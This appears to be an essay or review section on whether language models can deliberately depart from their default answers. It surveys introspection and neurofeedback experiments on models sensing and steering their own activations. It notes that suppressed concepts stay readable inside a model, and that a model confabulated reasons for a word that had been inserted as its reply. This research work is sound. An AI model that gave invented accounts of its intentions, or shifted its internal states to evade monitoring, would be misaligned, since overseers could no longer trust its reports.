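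The manuscript addresses two objections. The first is that human speech also has causes, which are just too complex to trace. The manuscript replies that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, and that complexity alone doesn't explain why people's words fit the situation. It also cites Chomsky's criticism that the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory could identify the stimulus for a remark only after someone had made the remark. The second objection is that one could add randomness to a model, or let AI agents run freely. The manuscript replies that randomness doesn't make behaviour appropriate, and that agents still act on goals and signals from outside. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people register the agents and direct what they post about, and a timer prompts the agents to take part.

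This may be a real difference between people and models, but it doesn't distinguish them when the departure is requested, because a request is an identifiable stimulus for a person too. The people who tried to give different answers from each other in the copies experiment were also following instructions. They may have been free to refuse, but models sometimes refuse too, and on the manuscript's account a refusal would presumably be one more output that the input determines.

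Knowing the stimulus lets us predict that a model will name a fruit when asked for one, but we can predict the same of a volunteer in an experiment. To learn which fruit the model will name, we usually have to run it. According to the manuscript, science might one day explain ordinary human speech. If so, the contrast between people and models rests partly on how little we know about the causes of human speech, and that can't show that a person's departure is deliberate and a model's isn't.

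### Four criteria

It is better to define a deliberate departure by how the model behaves. The working definition requires that the request cause the change and that the change be aimed at the model's own default. The skeptical argument is a reason to add two more conditions, that the model choose the replacement and that the ability carry over to new tasks.

The request must cause the change, because otherwise a thief that turned up by chance would count as deliberate. The change must also be aimed at the model's own default, because otherwise durian would count even for a model that had merely learned to link it with the word "unusual".

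For a departure to be deliberate, the model has to choose the replacement. A request could instead make its answers more erratic, so that it replaces its default river metaphor sometimes with a thief and sometimes with nonsense. A chosen replacement fits the task, and it changes appropriately when the user adds a condition, such as that the metaphor should suit a child. The choice can still involve some randomness, as when a model selects ten good metaphors and picks one of them at random.

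Finally, the ability has to carry over to defaults the model wasn't trained to avoid. Developers could train a model to avoid rivers in metaphors about time, but this would produce a new habit. Parikh's census has 96 categories, and many defaults differ between chat and JSON. A model that avoided its own default in nearly all of these cases, without training on the task, would need either a huge set of separate associations or a general way of identifying what it would usually say, and the second would be much more plausible.

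None of these conditions involves awareness. Psychologists call the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking metacognition, but Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition for language models in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. One definition they list, which is close to the approach here, requires observable signs that a model keeps up its performance by changing strategy when the constraints of a task change.

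The table applies the four criteria to the main experiments.

| Experiment | Depends on the request | Aimed at the model's own default | Replacement chosen | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Choose otherwise" metaphors (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Probably | Not tested | Unclear | 12 topics |
| An unusual fruit (Parikh) | Yes | No sign of it | Suitable, but mostly two fruits | Not tested |
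| List of banned names (Mozo Quesada and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but researchers identified it | Partly | Four languages, one task |
| Changing a hidden answer (Ackerman) | Yes | Possibly | Yes, for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Two sets of questions |
| Differing from a copy (Ballestero and colleagues) | Yes | Shared defaults only | Partly | 12 categories |
| Typos and other odd instructions (Zhang, Lei and colleagues) | Probably | Habits assumed, not measured | Largely by the user | Eight types |
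| Several answers with probabilities (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) | Yes | No | A program or the user picks | Poems, stories and jokes |

No experiment clearly meets all four criteria. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o come closest when they change a hidden answer, but they could have done this by rejecting the option that looked most likely to be true. The evidence is weakest on the criterion about the model's own default, and models' poor results on self-prediction give reason to doubt that they would do well on a direct test.

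### Thinking about aquariums

Behaviour alone may not show whether a model uses information about itself, so some researchers have looked at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The best-known work is *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published in October 2025. It covers nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 family to Claude Opus 4.1.

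Lindsey first found the direction in a model's activations that represents a given word. He prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. Then he asked the model to write an unrelated sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something such as aquariums, and measured how closely its activations lined up with the direction for that word.

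The two prompts are almost identical and call for the same sentence, so they are well matched. In every model, the word was more active after "think" than after "don't think". Promising a reward for thinking about the word, rather than threatening punishment, had a similar effect. Changing a remark such as "I don't often think about aquariums" to "I often think about aquariums" had little or no effect, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to positive or negative wording. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's activity faded to the baseline by the last layer, where the network settles on its next token, but in the Claude 3 models it remained above the baseline.

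This shows that an instruction can change a model's internal state while the text stays the same, but it probably doesn't show self-knowledge. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated the experiment with 14 open models and found the effect in all of them, even one with only 270 million parameters, with no clear trend by size. The researchers suspect a simple mechanism: the instruction marks a word as worth attending to, so later tokens pick up more information about it. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports that the effect appeared only in the second half of the network and was small compared with its variation.

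Models can do a little more than switch a concept on or off. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* tested 25 open models and found that most could make a concept stronger or weaker in their activations on command, and could do so during a particular part of a task, but couldn't control which layer it appeared in. In a discussion of the results, a commenter objected that "different prompts simply induce different task-conditioned representations", which applies the earlier skeptical argument to activations instead of answers. Another participant replied that they didn't see precisely what the difference was.

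We also learn little about defaults from these experiments, because the prompt names the word. But they help explain why withholding is difficult, since suppressed concepts remain readable inside a model, as Ramnauth and Scassellati also found.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a departure is deliberate. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as *bread*, as the model's reply. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, the reply was usually that it was an accident.

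He repeated this after adding the direction for *bread* to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended. Adding the direction for a different word, or adding *bread* after the reply, didn't have the same effect. The model therefore seems to have compared the inserted word with its own earlier activations rather than only rereading the conversation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

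A model that can check a word against what it was about to say has part of what it needs to recognize its default. But here the check came after the word was in the conversation. To avoid naming a river, the model would have to make this check before it answered and act on the result. Lindsey suggests the check could be a narrow mechanism that helps models notice when users insert words into their responses.

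The experiment also shows why a model's account of its intentions is poor evidence. After the manipulation, Claude Opus 4.1 invented reasons why *bread* had come to mind. A model's claim that it deliberately avoided the river may also be invented.

In a third experiment, Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. To succeed, a model had to report the insertion before mentioning the concept, and then identify the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an inserted thought in 100 trials without one. It did best with abstract nouns such as *justice* and *betrayal*. No base model did better than its false alarm rate would predict, so post-training seems to matter for this ability.

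The lack of false alarms makes the successes hard to dismiss as guesses, but the model still failed about four times in five. Lindsey used only a few prompts, and models never encounter inserted activations in normal use. The experiments don't show how often a model uses information about its own states when someone asks it for an unusual metaphor.

### Feedback from a model's own activations

In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a signal derived from their own brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They showed a model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's own activations along one direction. There were three tasks:

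- **Reporting.** The model predicts the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control.** The model writes a sentence that should produce activations with a given label.
- **Implicit control.** The researchers supply the sentence, and the model has to shift its activations towards a given label.

Reporting improved with more examples. It worked best for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences and worst for directions that accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Explicit control followed a similar pattern, and control of the morality direction was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. Implicit control was much weaker and almost absent in the early layers.

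A model could succeed at explicit control without any access to its activations. If kind acts have the label 1, it only has to write about a kind act, as anyone who read the examples could. Even in the implicit task, a model might plan to write about a kind act before the researchers replace its sentence, and its activations could reflect that plan. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence against pure pattern-matching in the reporting task. When the researchers directly changed the internal states of Gemma and Llama models, the models' reports changed too, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

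*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the clues in the text. The models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score from 0 to 100, and the prompt didn't explain what the score measured. The score rewarded opposite internal states in different sessions, so a model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite directions.

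Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Aoki and colleagues conclude that control was not reliable, because all the effects were small and more than half of the significant ones came from one of the three datasets. But they corrected for the number of tests, so 45 significant results are too many to be due to chance, and a weak, inconsistent ability seems more likely than none.

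Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested whether models were controlling their activations or only choosing the right sentences. They had one model write sentences and computed the score from another model's activations. On a scale where 98% of reference sentences fall within a range of 100 points, Gemma 4 31B moved its own score by 24 points in 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But each moved other models' scores by similar amounts. The models had learned which sentences moved the score, and they had no detectable advantage when it came from their own activations. Similarly, other models often predict a model's behaviour about as well as the model itself does.

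In a second experiment with ten models, the sentence stayed fixed. Scores can drift as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers also ran sessions with random numbers in place of the real scores. They measured control as

$$(R_{\text{raise}}-C_{\text{raise}})-(R_{\text{lower}}-C_{\text{lower}})$$

where $R$ is the average score with real feedback, $C$ is the average with random feedback, and the labels give the instruction. Suppose random feedback leads to a score of 51 under both instructions, while real feedback leads to 52 when the model tries to raise the score and 50 when it tries to lower it. The result is 2 points. After 30 turns, only two of the ten models showed a difference of more than 1 point: Qwen3.5-27B reached 1.8 and Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1. Gemma 4 31B reached 0.4, and the rest were within 0.2 points of zero.

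A few recent models can shift their activations slightly through feedback alone, but much of the larger effect in earlier work probably came from choosing suitable text. Choosing suitable text is what matters to a user who wants a different metaphor. A model can write about a thief without fine control of its activations, but to depart from its default deliberately, it needs some way to tell that it would otherwise have written about a river.

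### Control and conscious intention

People often use "deliberate" to mean consciously intended, but none of these experiments tests for conscious intention. Ji-An and colleagues say their use of words such as "metacognition" doesn't imply consciousness, and Lindsey doesn't try to settle whether models have subjective experience. The four criteria concern functional control, meaning that a system uses information about its own tendencies to change what it does. A model could meet all four without experiencing anything. Readers who think "deliberate" requires experience may prefer to call such a departure "controlled".

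Philosophers also distinguish access-conscious information, which a system can report, reason with and use to guide action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines something similar to access in models and takes no position on experience. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a network's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens picked up *halfway* and *done*, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. When a post-trained model failed to suppress a forbidden thought, the lens picked up *damn*. This suggests that the network registered the failure in some form, but it doesn't show that the model felt frustrated.

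Researchers could use the same method on a departure. If a model is asked for an unusual metaphor and chooses a thief, they could use the lens to check whether *river* was active beforehand, then remove that activity. If the model starts using rivers again, the representation was probably helping it avoid them. Removing the activity might also make the model less likely to write *river* at all, so they would need to test the removal on a neutral prompt too.
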